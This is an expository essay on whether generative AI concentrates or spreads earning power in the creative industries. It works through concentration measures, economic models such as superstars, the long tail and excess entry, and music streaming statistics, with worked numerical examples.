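# Whether Generative AI Concentrates or Disperses Economic Power in Creative Industries

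## The question, the industry's layers and the measures of concentration

Generative AI has made text, images, music and video cheap to produce, and people who study or work in the creative industries disagree about who gains. Some expect earning power to spread to people previously kept out by a lack of money or training, or by where they live. Others expect most of the gains to go to the companies that own computing power, AI models, online platforms and copyright catalogues. Part of the disagreement arises because "concentration" has several meanings, and it can rise in one sense while falling in another.

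DCMS, the UK's culture department, still uses the definition of the creative industries that the government adopted in 2001: those that begin in individual creativity, skill and talent and can produce wealth and jobs through the "generation and exploitation of intellectual property". Officials decide which industries qualify by the share of their jobs that are in creative occupations. The usual threshold is 30%, according to Creative PEC's *National statistics on the Creative Industries*. Publishing, architecture and much of computing meet it. A designer employed by a bank is not counted, because banking is not classed as a creative industry. Creative UK's *Quarterly Stats Bulletin* (2026) puts the sector's output at £150.3 billion in the year to March 2026, or 5.87% of the UK economy's value added. The dispute over AI concerns a narrower group: books, journalism, music, pictures, film, television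 and games.

Generative AI models learn patterns from very large collections of existing work and produce new work on request, usually from a written instruction. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, lists whole novels, photorealistic images and soundalike music among the works these models now make at extremely low cost. Training and running the models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Some developers keep their models private and sell access to them, while others publish open-weight models that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

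### Two positions

Supporters of the democratization thesis hold that AI tools let many more people make, sell and earn from creative work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched a video app in September 2025 with the post *Sora 2*, in which he wrote that creativity might be about to go through a "Cambrian explosion" and remarked on how open the playing field felt. Furze's *Generative AI doesn't "democratize creativity"* quotes at length the journalist Matthew Hutson, who gives the example of someone at home with an idea for a film who no longer has to raise millions to try it out. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) argue in *Dream Machine* that technical execution (drawing, lighting, mixing, editing) was the bottleneck of professional work for a century and is now becoming a utility, which leaves taste and intent worth paying for.

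The thesis also covers who can enter creative work and on what terms. Early creative careers pay badly and depend on personal networks, which favours people with money behind them, as UC Davis' *The Digital Undertow* points out in discussing film and television. A tool that shortens this stage would most help people without that money. It would also change bargaining power, the ability to set terms because the other side has few alternatives. A band that needs a label's money to record an album has to accept the label's terms. If the band can make the same album at home for the price of a subscription, it can refuse those terms, and it should get a better contract even if it signs.

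Those who expect concentration accept that production gets cheaper, but their argument depends on what stays scarce. *The Price of a Pitch* (Avis, 2026) illustrates this with a sausage stall at Manchester's Christmas markets, using figures by the writer Henry Fudge. A trader who sells 250 bratwursts a day for 40 days at £8 each takes £80,000 and keeps about £7,000. Around £28,000 goes to whoever controls the ground, through the pitch fee and a fifth of the card takings. On this view, AI has made creative work cheaper to produce but has not lowered the price of a place to sell it, so any savings on production can go to whoever controls that place.

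The writer Cory Doctorow, on the blog Pluralistic, counted five big publishers, four big studios and three big record labels, and argued that this market structure determines what creators receive. In Doctorow's account, creators have become poorer over 40 years in which copyright grew longer and broader and the entertainment industry more profitable. *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy* (Tang, 2025) argues that intellectual property law, by aiming at more output, has increased concentration among the firms that own such property and deepened inequality among creators. EFF, a US digital rights group, likens giving creators new copyrights to giving a bullied child more lunch money. *How Artists and Fans Became Powerless* (McGlynn, 2026) argues that because AI models require music in bulk, musicians are indispensable as a group but individually expendable.

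The two sides also differ over whether there was much of a barrier for AI to remove. Furze argues that anyone with the device and connection that AI tools require already had access to free software such as the image editor GIMP. The musician Peter Gabriel, interviewed in *Peter Gabriel on his full moon albums, the future of AI* (Fox, 2026), sees the barrier as the ten or twenty years spent learning. He welcomes its removal but expects the same tools to eliminate a great many jobs.

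### The layers a payment passes through

A listener pays a monthly fee to a music streaming service, which keeps part of the money and passes the rest to the copyright owner. The owner pays the musician what the musician's contract provides. The musician spends some of that on software, perhaps including an AI model, and the model's developer pays for compute. A party at any of these layers can ask for more, and how much more depends on how easily the others could do without it.

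Buyers include readers, listeners and viewers, as well as businesses that commission work, such as advertisers and magazines. A single reader cannot negotiate the price of a novel and can only decline to buy it. A large commissioner has more bargaining power because many freelancers compete for the same job.

The next layer is platforms, which include online bookshops, streaming services, video sites, and marketplaces for stock images or freelance work. They have power because they hold the audience and run the ranking systems that determine which works people see. A songwriter who leaves a large streaming service loses most listeners but removes only a tiny part of its catalogue. McGlynn adds that artists often depend on deals whose terms they cannot see.

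Rights holders are the people or companies that own the copyright, often a label, publisher or studio rather than the artist. A big catalogue gives its owner leverage because a streaming service would lose subscribers without it, and AI developers may want to license it for training. The owner can threaten to withdraw the whole catalogue at once, which no single author in it can do.

Creators are writers, musicians, illustrators, performers and directors, along with people who now work mainly by instructing a model. Some can get strong terms because they have a known name, a loyal following or a style that is hard to copy. The rest are easier to replace, so their bargaining power would have to come from acting together. For that reason, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers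 and artists need to negotiate as groups with the companies that build AI products.

Models and tools come from developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, software firms like Adobe that add generative features to existing programs, and specialist music generators such as Suno and Udio. These companies gain power over creators when no rival tool is as good, or when a creator's files and habits are tied to one program. Competing models and open-weight models reduce that power. The compute layer beneath them consists of chip makers and the cloud companies that run data centres. They hold their position because capacity is expensive to build and every model developer needs it.

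The chain has variants. A company may ask a model for an illustration it would once have commissioned, and its payment then goes to the developer and on to the compute provider, without reaching any illustrator, platform or copyright owner. Licence fees for training data go the other way, from developers to rights holders. Some firms also occupy several layers. Google builds data centres, trains models and owns YouTube, so a payment can pass through three layers without leaving the company.

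### Four meanings of concentration

When people say that AI concentrates or disperses economic power, they may mean the number of sellers, the distribution of income among them, the share that intermediaries keep, or control over terms.

The number of sellers is the easiest measure to count and the one on which the democratization thesis is strongest. But the number of sellers can rise while income becomes less equal, because of the superstar effect, in which small differences in appeal become very large differences in income when one work can serve everyone. New sellers may also add to the long tail, the many works that each sell little but together can form a sizeable part of a market.

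The intermediaries' share is another separate measure. Suppose buyers spend 100 units on creative work, of which platforms and rights holders keep 25 and creators divide 75. If spending then grows to 120 and the intermediaries' cut rises to 40%, creators divide 72. Their total has fallen even though the market has grown, and if each creator still gets the same proportion of that total, every measure of inequality among them is unchanged.

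Control over terms means the power to change fees, rankings, access or the use of a creator's work for training. A platform that has charged 30% for years may still be able to raise its fee at a month's notice, so the fee alone understates its power. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for creative workers between productive empowerment (being able to make more) and process autonomy (deciding where and how AI enters the work). It argues that technical capacity and institutional power need not grow together. UNESCO's survey of more than 120 countries also found, according to CoinGeek's *Creators face major revenue losses by 2028, UNESCO warns*, that technologies like AI have widened access to creative tools but made creators' livelihoods more precarious. The losses in the title are projections of 24% for music creators and 21% for audiovisual creators.

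### Top share, HHI and Gini

A top share is the part of total income or sales that goes to a specified top group, such as the 25 best-selling titles or the highest-earning 1% of authors. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how income or sales are distributed within that group or below it.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) covers the whole market by adding up the squares of every participant's percentage share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, whose squares (900, 900, 400 and 400) sum to 2,600. The index approaches zero when many firms of similar size compete and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. US authorities treat markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Because squaring gives large firms extra weight, the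 HHI can differ between markets with the same top-four share. Four firms with 25 percent each have an HHI of 2,500, and four with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent have 5,200, but the top-four share is 100 percent in both cases.

An HHI depends on how the market is defined. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* computes shares within a "relevant market", which must be defined first. A publisher with 60% of romance e-books and 5% of all books adds 3,600 points to the index for the first market and 25 points to the index for the second.

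The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where all earn the same, to 1, where one participant has everything. It is the average gap between the incomes of two participants picked at random, divided by twice the average income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where xᵢ is the income of participant i, n the number of participants and x̄ their average income.

An invented market shows how the measures can change. Before AI, 100 creators share 100 units of income. Afterwards, 300 creators share 120 units. The last two rows are calculated assuming equal incomes within the top ten and equal incomes among everyone else.

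| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | 100 | 300 |
| Total income | 100 | 120 |
| Income of the top ten | 50 | 66 |
| Top ten's share | 50% | 55% |
| Income of everyone else | 50 | 54 |
| Average for everyone else | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Gini | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| HHI among creators | 278 | 309 |

The table contains evidence for and against the democratization thesis. Sellers have tripled, and creators outside the top ten together earn more than before. But the top ten have pulled further ahead, and average earnings among everyone else have dropped by two thirds.

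The drop in the average is also weaker evidence than it seems of how incumbents, the creators who were there before AI, have fared. Suppose the top ten are the same people throughout. If the other 90 incumbents now earn 0.50 each, they have lost only a tenth of their income, and the 200 newcomers share the remaining 9 units. If all 290 people outside the top ten earn the same amount, those 90 incumbents have lost two thirds of their income. Researchers need data that follow the same people over time to distinguish these cases and measure crowding out, which happens when incumbents produce or sell less because AI-made work competes with theirs.

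The top ten and the top 10% also differ when the number of sellers changes. Among 100 creators the two groups coincide, but among 300 the top 10% has 30 members. Suppose that in the example the top ten instead earn 54 of the 120 units after AI, the next twenty earn 18 and the remaining 270 earn 48. The top ten's share then falls from 50% to 45%, while the top 10%'s share rises from 50% to 60%, so concentration falls by one measure and rises by the other. Entry alone can produce much of this difference. If 900 people who sell nothing join the original 100, nobody's income changes and the top ten still earn half, but the top 10%, now 100 people, earn everything and the Gini rises from 0.40 to 0.94.

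The HHI in the table hardly changes and stays far below 1,000, because no creator has more than a few percent of the market. But if all 300 creators sell through four shops with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, the HHI for shops is 2,600. A market can therefore be highly concentrated among shops even when it is not concentrated among creators.

### Telling AI's effect from other changes

Politano notes that media firms say little about their use of AI, partly for fear of a backlash and partly to protect their copyrights. Researchers therefore often infer its effect from a difference-in-differences study, which subtracts the change in a similar unaffected group from the change in an affected group. If commissions fall by 30% for illustrators and 10% for photographers after an image model appears, the estimated effect is a fall of 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if commissions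 for the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) calls the key assumption, and only if AI has not affected photographers. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) warns of such spillovers. If displaced illustrators take work from photographers, the true effect is larger than 20 points.

Studies of books and articles also need to identify which texts AI wrote, and how reliably they can do so depends on how much of the writing it did. Detection now works well on text that AI produced in full. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the commercial detector Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of such texts. Among 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

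Text that a model has rewritten is harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite human abstracts, then ran an earlier version of Pangram on the originals and the rewrites. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 originals but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. A fall in the detected share of AI books could therefore mean only that authors had switched models. Desai and colleagues also define AI prose more broadly than Pangram does. They include any text that has passed through a model, even if the model changed about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram requires a minimum amount of editing. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI catches more of the lightly edited text, though *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*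 (2026) reports much higher rates of false accusation when mixed labels count.

There are better methods than AI detectors for checking a single disputed author. Avis reports that the Caine Prize cleared Simbarashe Kundizeza without a detector, by checking the metadata on the writer's drafts and emails from the time of writing. Nobody can do that for every book in a shop, so counts of AI-written titles rely on detectors and are likely to be too low where authors use AI to rewrite their own drafts.

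## How cheaper production changes who earns

People deciding whether to write a book or record an album compare the cost with what they expect to get back. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, begin with this decision and count both revenue and personal satisfaction as returns. When AI cuts the cost, more projects become worthwhile and more works reach the market. Economic models differ on whether the extra works sell, whose sales they take, and who can charge for what AI has not made cheaper.

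### More releases, more winners

Publishers, record labels and film studios pay for a work before they know whether anyone wants it. The economist Richard Caves made this unpredictability a central theme of his 2000 book on the creative industries. In 2018 Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel applied the idea to music, arguing that lower costs can lead to the release of many songs of uncertain quality, some of which turn out to be good.

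The argument depends on how badly labels predict sales. If they could predict perfectly, they would already release every album worth releasing, and cheaper recording would add only albums that sell less than any already released. Suppose instead that labels release 1,000 albums a year, that 1% become hits, and that the 2,000 albums they turn down would each have had half that chance of becoming a hit. Releasing those as well doubles the number of hits from 10 to 20, and the ten new hits come from musicians the labels misjudged.

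Digitization mostly made it cheaper to record and distribute what musicians could already play, whereas AI can change the work itself. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that AI may help talented writers write better or faster, and may let unskilled people produce books they could not otherwise have written. They therefore treat the number and quality of works separately.

Quality here means appeal to buyers, and they infer it from sales with a logit model. Each buyer picks the work with the highest sum of its average appeal, δ, and a random personal taste, or else buys nothing. A work's sales are then proportional to exp(δ), and consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, is proportional to

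log(1 + Σⱼ exp(δⱼ))

where j runs over all the works on sale and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

If ten works each have exp(δ) = 0.1, the sum is 1, so half of all potential buyers buy something, each work sells to 5% of potential buyers, and surplus is log 2, or 0.69. Adding twenty works of the same quality raises the sum to 3. Three quarters of potential buyers now buy and surplus doubles to 1.39, but each work's share falls to 2.5%, so the original ten lose half their sales. If the twenty new works are instead poor, with exp(δ) = 0.005, surplus rises only to 0.74 and the original works lose about 5% of their sales. Poor works have little effect in this model because buyers can pick out the good ones without effort.

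Reimers and Waldfogel work through three cases in which the quality of new works follows a normal distribution. If only the number of works rises, the average quality and the quality at each percentile stay the same, but the work at any given rank improves. With 2,000 releases instead of 1,000, the 200th-best is as good as the 100th-best used to be. If only the average falls, quality falls at every percentile and every rank. If the number rises while the average falls, quality falls at every percentile, but the work at a given rank may be better or worse than before.

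Tripling releases from 1,000 to 3,000 shows how the third case works, and is close to what happened to new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. If quality is normally distributed, the 100th-best of 1,000 works is at the top 10% mark, 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The 100th-best of 3,000 is at the top 3.3% mark, 1.83 standard deviations above the average. The average can therefore fall by about 0.55 standard deviations before the 100th-best work is worse than it was. The table gives approximate figures for other ranks, in standard deviations.

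| Rank | Quality among 1,000 | Quality among 3,000, same average | Fall in average it can tolerate | Net change if the average falls by 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500th | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | +0.52 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.83 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.71 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Best | 3.09 | 3.40 | 0.31 | −0.14 |

Tripling the number of attempts improves the top ranks less than the middle ranks, because a normal distribution thins out faster further from the average. A smaller drop in average quality is therefore enough to cancel the gain at the top, so cheap entry can improve the middle ranks and leave the top unchanged or worse. A narrower spread has a similar effect. If AI-assisted works resemble each other, so that the standard deviation shrinks by a fifth while the average stays the same, the 100th-best work still improves (from 1.28 to 1.47) but the 10th-best gets worse (from 2.33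 to 2.17).

This assumes that the 3,000 works come from one new distribution. If the original 1,000 works still appeared unchanged alongside 2,000 others, the work at each rank would be at least as good as before. So if the top works get worse, some of the people who used to make the best works must have stopped or be making weaker ones.

In the same model, entry alone reduces the share of sales going to a fixed number of top works, but it doesn't make sales more equal across the market as a whole. Sales are proportional to exp(δ), so a fall in average δ that affects every work equally doesn't change their relative sales. If δ has a standard deviation of 1, the top 10% of works take about 39% of sales before and after the tripling, and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.52, but the share of the ten best-selling works falls from about 9% to about 4%.

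### Superstars and the long tail

The standard deviation matters so much because of the superstar effect, which Sherwin Rosen set out in a 1981 article. A listener in Rosen's model gives up time as well as money. If p is the price of a performance, s the value of the listener's time and z the quality, each unit of enjoyment costs (p + s)/z. Listeners choose whoever is cheapest on this measure, so every performer who has an audience must offer the same cost per unit, v. The price each can charge is therefore

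p = vz − s

With v = 1 and s = 6, a performer of quality 10 can charge 4 and one of quality 11 can charge 5, so a 10% difference in quality gives a 25% difference in price. The better performer also sells more, because a higher price justifies serving more people. If the cost of serving one more listener rises in proportion to audience size, the audience grows in proportion to price. Revenues are then in the ratio 16 to 25, so the better performer's revenue is 56% higher.

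When recording or broadcasting makes it cheaper to serve large audiences, performers expand and competition pushes v down, say to 0.8. The two performers now charge 2 and 2.8, and the better one earns nearly twice as much as the other. A performer of quality 7, who used to charge 1, could not attract listeners even for free and drops out. In *The economics of superstars*, Ormerod gives streaming as the modern case, since streaming a film to ten million people costs virtually the same as streaming it to ten.

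Streaming had already made copies almost free, and generative AI now lowers the cost of making the work itself. In Rosen's terms, AI adds performers, which pushes v down and squeezes the weakest, but it also changes the gaps in quality. If a tool raises one performer's quality from 10 to 10.8 and leaves another's at 11, then with v = 1 the revenue gap between them shrinks from 56% to under 9%. A tool that helps weaker creators more than the best ones could therefore spread income more evenly, unless the fall in v cancels the gain.

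The condition about quality matters only if audiences choose stars for their quality. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) disputes Rosen's belief that stars are more talented than less successful artists. He argues that people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the work and can discuss it with others, so they gain by choosing someone already well known. If so, two equally good singers can earn very unequal incomes, and AI could close every gap in technique without changing which artists audiences choose.

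In *The Long Tail*, an October 2004 article for Wired, Chris Anderson expected sales to shift from hits toward slow sellers. A record shop had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to pay for the half inch of shelf it took up, and a cinema needed about 1,500 people over two weeks to justify showing a film. A film with half a million potential fans across the United States could fall short of that if they lived too far apart. An online shop pays almost nothing to list one more title, so a slow seller is as worthwhile to stock as a hit.

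The average Barnes & Noble bookshop carried 130,000 titles, and Anderson reported that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000. The music service Rhapsody streamed more songs from outside its top 10,000 than from inside it. But these are totals for the whole tail, and they are a poor guide to what any one musician in it earned. Rhapsody offered 735,000 tracks, so if the two groups had drawn equal numbers of streams, the average track in the top 10,000 would have had more than 70 times as many as the average track outside it.

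Anderson also argued that the long tail depends on recommendations. MP3.com, founded in 1997, let any band upload its music, but most found no new listeners because the site had few familiar songs for visitors to start from. Netflix carried the hits too, and 60% of its rentals came from recommendations. So the long tail needs a company that stocks everything and steers customers through it. That company earns a little on every sale, and each seller in the tail relies on its recommendations, so control over sales can become more concentrated even as sales spread across more works.

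### Entrants who take sales from others

In the logit example, half of the newcomers' sales came from people who had previously bought nothing and half came from the original ten works. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call the loss to existing sellers the business-stealing effect. In their model a firm first pays a set-up cost, K, and then competes with everyone else who has entered. When N firms are in the market and each produces q, one more entrant changes total welfare by

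W′(N) = π + N(P − c′) × dq/dN

where π is the entrant's profit, P the price, c′ the cost of one more unit, and dq/dN the change in each existing firm's output. That last quantity is negative if the entrant takes sales from others. Firms keep entering until π reaches zero. At that point the second term is still negative as long as price exceeds cost, so the last few entrants have made society worse off.

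Far more firms can enter a market than would be best. In an example with a straight-line demand curve, identical products and firms that choose how much to produce, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. The excess entry wastes only 7.8% and 3.8% of the potential surplus, respectively. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extend the result to industries with limited economies of scale, and find too little entry when new firms increase the sales of existing ones.

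The case against entry is weaker for songs and novels because they are not identical products. A new novel gives readers something they did not have before, and the author cannot collect the full value of that as profit. Mankiw and Whinston show that this extra variety can outweigh the business-stealing effect, in which case too few works appear. Which effect is larger depends on how readers substitute one work for another, and that has to be estimated from data. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* does this for radio, estimating how listening and advertising revenue vary with the number of stations in 135 American metropolitan areas. If an additional station barely raises total listening, it has taken most of its audience from the others.

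AI changes one part of this model, the set-up cost K. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the loss from excess entry disappears as K approaches zero, provided prices fall towards cost as the number of firms grows. But in their cartel example, prices don't fall as firms enter, and the loss stays at 50% of the potential surplus however small K becomes.

A streaming service with a fixed monthly fee resembles that cartel in that a new song does not make the subscription cheaper. Suppose subscribers pay 100 units in total, equally good songs share the money equally, and people keep releasing songs until a song earns just what it costs to make. If a song costs 1 to make, there are 100 songs. If AI cuts the cost to 0.1, there are 1,000 songs, and each earns 0.1. Economists call this dilution, which means that income per work falls because the number of works grows faster than total spending. Everyone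 who already had songs on the service earns 90% less per song, and the total spent on making songs is still 100.

### Who owns what the work still needs

An author whose book costs less to write still needs readers to find it. In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) asked why innovating companies often earn little from their inventions while imitators, customers and other firms do well. The outcome depends on how easily others can copy the innovation and on who owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to sell it, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service.

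In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a later revision of the article, Teece calls protection "tight" when copying is hard, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and "loose" when copying is almost impossible to prevent. Complementary assets may be generic, like the factory equipment for running shoes, which many suppliers can provide, or specialized, meaning that the innovation depends on them and there are few alternatives.

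EMI, a British company that also sold records, invented the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and provided both, and they could copy the scanner's main features by taking it apart once it was on the market. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Teece adds that when a few firms have complete control over specialized assets and the innovation is easy to copy, those firms could take all the profit, though such cases are rare.

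Generative AI weakens the protection of creative work without any change in the law. Copyright covers the text of a thriller but not its genre, pacing or general style, and a model can produce thousands of books with a similar feel. AI also makes some specialized assets generic, such as the recording and mixing that bands once needed a label's money to pay for. Audiences, places in the rankings, famous names and large catalogues remain scarce.

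When AI makes creative work cheaper to produce, the saving goes to whoever is hardest to replace. Suppose an album sells for 10 and AI cuts the cost of making it from 4 to 1. If the musician has devoted fans and several services compete to carry the album, the musician keeps the saving of 3. If many interchangeable musicians compete and so do the services, the price falls to 7 and listeners get the saving. If many interchangeable musicians all need the same service, it can raise its charge by up to 3 without leaving any of them worse off than they were before AI.

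A platform can also use AI against its own suppliers. In the model by Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Content Creation, and Platforms*, a search engine summarizes creators' pages and so captures a share, δ (a different quantity from the δ of the logit model), of the revenue that visits would have brought them. Creators enter as long as they can cover a fixed cost, e. Solving for the number of creators gives

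n = (1 − δ)B / (eσ)

where B is the total value of the attention that people spend on content and σ measures how readily they replace one creator's work with another's. With B = 1,000, e = 1 and σ = 5 there are 200 creators when the platform takes nothing, and 140 when it takes 30%. Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas find that the platform never gains by driving out all creators, since it needs their content, but they warn that small changes to the model can reverse their results.

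One such change is to let AI cut creators' own costs, which the model holds fixed. If e falls by half while the platform takes its 30%, the number of creators rises from 200 to 280. Each receives 2.5 units after the platform's share, down from 5, and the platform's income rises from zero to 300. The market would look more open if judged only by the number of sellers.

### A model with congestion

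Buyers in the models so far lose nothing by having more works to look through. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, assume that they do. A buyer who cares about quality to the degree θ gets

U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

from a work of quality q at price p, where D is the volume of AI-made content, η a scaling factor and β the buyer's sensitivity to the clutter. Creators differ in skill. Working by hand costs ½γq², which rises steeply with quality. Using AI costs a small fixed amount plus very little per unit of quality, but AI cannot exceed a ceiling. The baseline sets AI's running cost at 5% of the human cost and its ceiling at 65% of human quality.

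These assumptions split the market between AI work and much better handmade work. If γ is 2, a creator who could reach a quality of 0.70 by hand would do so at a cost of 0.49, while AI offers 0.65 for about 0.13. The handmade work would have to sell for 0.36 more to be worth making, so this creator and others of similar skill switch to AI. Only people far above the ceiling continue by hand, leaving a gap in the middle of the quality range. The model also has the least skilled creators leaving the market, which is hard to reconcile with its assumption that profit from AI does not depend on skill. If they earn as much from AI as anyone else who uses it, they have no reason to leave.

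In the static calculation, the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4% to 48.2%, and most AI customers are people who previously bought nothing. The share who buy from human creators falls from 14.4% to 12.8%, and human creators' price falls from 2.32 to 2.00. With the model's unit costs, their total margin before the platform's commission falls by about a third, from 0.19 to 0.13. The AI suppliers make 0.37. Zhang and Zhang report a 72.3% fall in the average price, but their prices and market shares give a fall of about 42%.

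They then simulate 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. The number of active human creators falls almost to zero between periods 40 and 60, and about 18% of the original number eventually survive by moving from technical to creative skill. The 18% is not a forecast, because a search program chose the settings to produce a market in which some humans survive and penalized settings that wiped them out early.

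The model also assumes that congestion reduces the value of human and AI work to buyers by the same amount, so it does not affect how they choose between the two. A buyer prefers the human work whenever θ exceeds (p_H − p_A)/(q_H − q_A), the difference in price divided by the difference in quality. Congestion only drives some people out of the market. If it made human works in particular harder to find, human creators would lose customers.

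The effect of AI use on total welfare depends on β. Welfare rises steadily with AI use when β is 0.5, but when β is 2.5 it falls sharply beyond a certain point. Zhang and Zhang chose a baseline of 2.0 because it makes welfare rise and then fall. Nobody has measured β for a real market in this model, so we cannot tell from the model which side of the peak any industry is on.

The gap in the middle exists because creators must choose between AI and working by hand. If the creator in the example starts from an AI draft of quality 0.65 and improves it to 0.70, paying only for the improvement, the extra cost is 0.0025 instead of 0.36, and the gap closes. How much of the middle survives depends on whether people can improve AI drafts at such a low cost, which will vary between a book cover and a symphony.

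In the simulation, the HHI rises from 174 to 1,462, and much of the increase comes from having only three AI suppliers. Three equal suppliers with a combined 60% of sales add 1,200 points. If 300 independent people used the same models and sold the results themselves, splitting that 60% equally, they would add 12 points. The model developers' power would then show up in the prices of their tools, not in the concentration of the market for finished works.

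*The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024) concludes that AI strengthens both winner-takes-all markets and the long tail. It reaches the first result by assuming that traffic rises as a power of quality and the second by assuming that AI increases variety. Neither assumption determines which effect is larger.

### When each model predicts dispersal or concentration

| Model | Income or sales disperse when | Income or sales concentrate when |
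|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable success | Gatekeepers reject many works that would have sold, and new works are nearly as good on average | Gatekeepers already forecast well, or new works are much worse or very alike |
| Superstars | AI helps weaker creators more than the best, and audiences choose by quality | Serving a huge audience costs little more than serving a small one, or audiences follow famous names |
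| Long tail | Listing a work costs almost nothing and recommendations lead buyers beyond the hits | Buyers cannot find niche works; control concentrates in the platform even when sales spread |
| Excess entry | New works take sales from existing ones, so more sellers share the income and each gets less | Never among sellers, because the model treats them as identical |
| Complementary assets | The other things a work needs are generic, or several owners compete to supply them | Works are easy to imitate and a few firms own a scarce asset |
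| Platform with its own AI | Creators' entry costs fall by more than the platform's share rises | The platform takes more revenue and entry costs stay the same |
| Congestion and market split | Many independent sellers use AI and can improve its drafts by hand | A few AI suppliers sell directly, or creators must choose between AI and handwork |

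## What digital technology did to music and publishing before AI

Costs fell sharply for musicians and authors before generative AI arrived, and their experience is a partial test of the models. In each field, many more people began to sell their work, and most of them came to reach their audience through a new company. Music revenue fell by more than half during this period, while book sales held up.

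### Music after Napster

In the late 1990s more musicians began to record on home computers instead of hiring a studio, and in 1999 the file-sharing service Napster let listeners copy songs from one another for free. Apple opened its iTunes download store in 2003. Streaming services then sold access to almost all recorded music for a monthly fee, and Spotify entered the UK market in 2008. *Music and streaming* (2022), a study by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that UK recorded music revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell from £1,868 million in 2001 to £761 million in 2015. It then rose to £1,115 million by 2021, with about three quarters coming from streaming.

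Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, report that worldwide music revenue fell by 70% after 1999, yet the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. Their model assumes that people keep releasing songs until they expect the next one only to break even. On that assumption, the tripling implies that the cost of releasing a song fell from about $1,800 to $19.

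They then asked what listeners gained. They estimated how appealing each song was from sales of digital tracks in 17 countries in 2011, and forecast that appeal from things known before release, such as the artist's past sales, age, genre and label. The forecast explained about a third of the variation in the success of new songs in the United States. Next, they simulated a market without two thirds of that year's new songs. Removing the songs that had sold worst cost American listeners $0.51 million. Removing the songs that had looked least promising before release cost them $10.09 million, about 20 times as much, because some of those had become hits. The larger sum is their estimate of what digitization added, since labels would have turned away the unpromising songs when releases were expensive.

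The ratio of 20 depends on how badly labels forecast. When Aguiar and Waldfogel improved the forecast so that it explained 43% of the variation instead of 32%, the ratio fell to 7.6. Labels hear the songs and meet the artists, which a statistical model cannot do, so the true ratio may be nearer the lower figure. The gain is also small in dollars. Including the extra songs from earlier years, it came to about $43 million in 2011, when Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music. This figure measures the benefit to listeners, not how much the newly admitted musicians earned.

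### Where the streams went

The number of artists with any streams in the UK nearly doubled between 2014 and 2020, according to Competition and Markets Authority counts for a sample month, roughly October, in each year.

| UK streams in the month | Artists in 2014 | Artists in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 190 | 1,723 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | 1,610 | 8,322 |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 26,804 | 87,177 |
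| Under 1,000 | 189,546 | 326,881 |

Every group grew, and the top groups grew fastest. Much of the growth came from listeners switching from CDs and downloads to streaming, so the table doesn't show that nine times as many musicians had large audiences.

The share of streams going to the top percentages of artists hardly changed between 2014 and 2020. The top 0.4% had 63% to 65% of streams, the top 1% had 78% to 80%, and the top 10% had 98%. But the number of artists in the top 0.4% grew from about 870 to about 1,700, so about twice as many people shared the same proportion of streams. Concentration fell when measured by a fixed number of tracks. The 100 most popular tracks took 10.3% of UK streams in 2016 and 4.4% in 2021.

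Those figures also show that UK artists between the top 1% and the top 10% kept just under a fifth of all streams for the whole period. They started with a small share but did not lose it to the stars. This bears on the claim in Outlook Business' *Scaling peaks* that "the middle has dropped out of music" as listeners turn to fewer stars.

Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School tested the long tail theory on Rhapsody, one of Anderson's examples. She analysed its subscribers' listening in 2008 and found that the top 10% of tracks had 78% of plays and the top 1% had 32%. This is compatible with Anderson's figures, since the 10,000 hits in his comparison were about 1.4% of the catalogue. The tracks outside those hits had a large share of plays together, but the bottom 90% of the catalogue had 22%.

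New musicians also compete with older recordings. Record shops cleared out slow sellers to make room, but streaming services can keep them available. Music more than a year old made up 76% of UK streams in 2017 and 86% in 2021, and investors now pay large sums for the rights to old songs.

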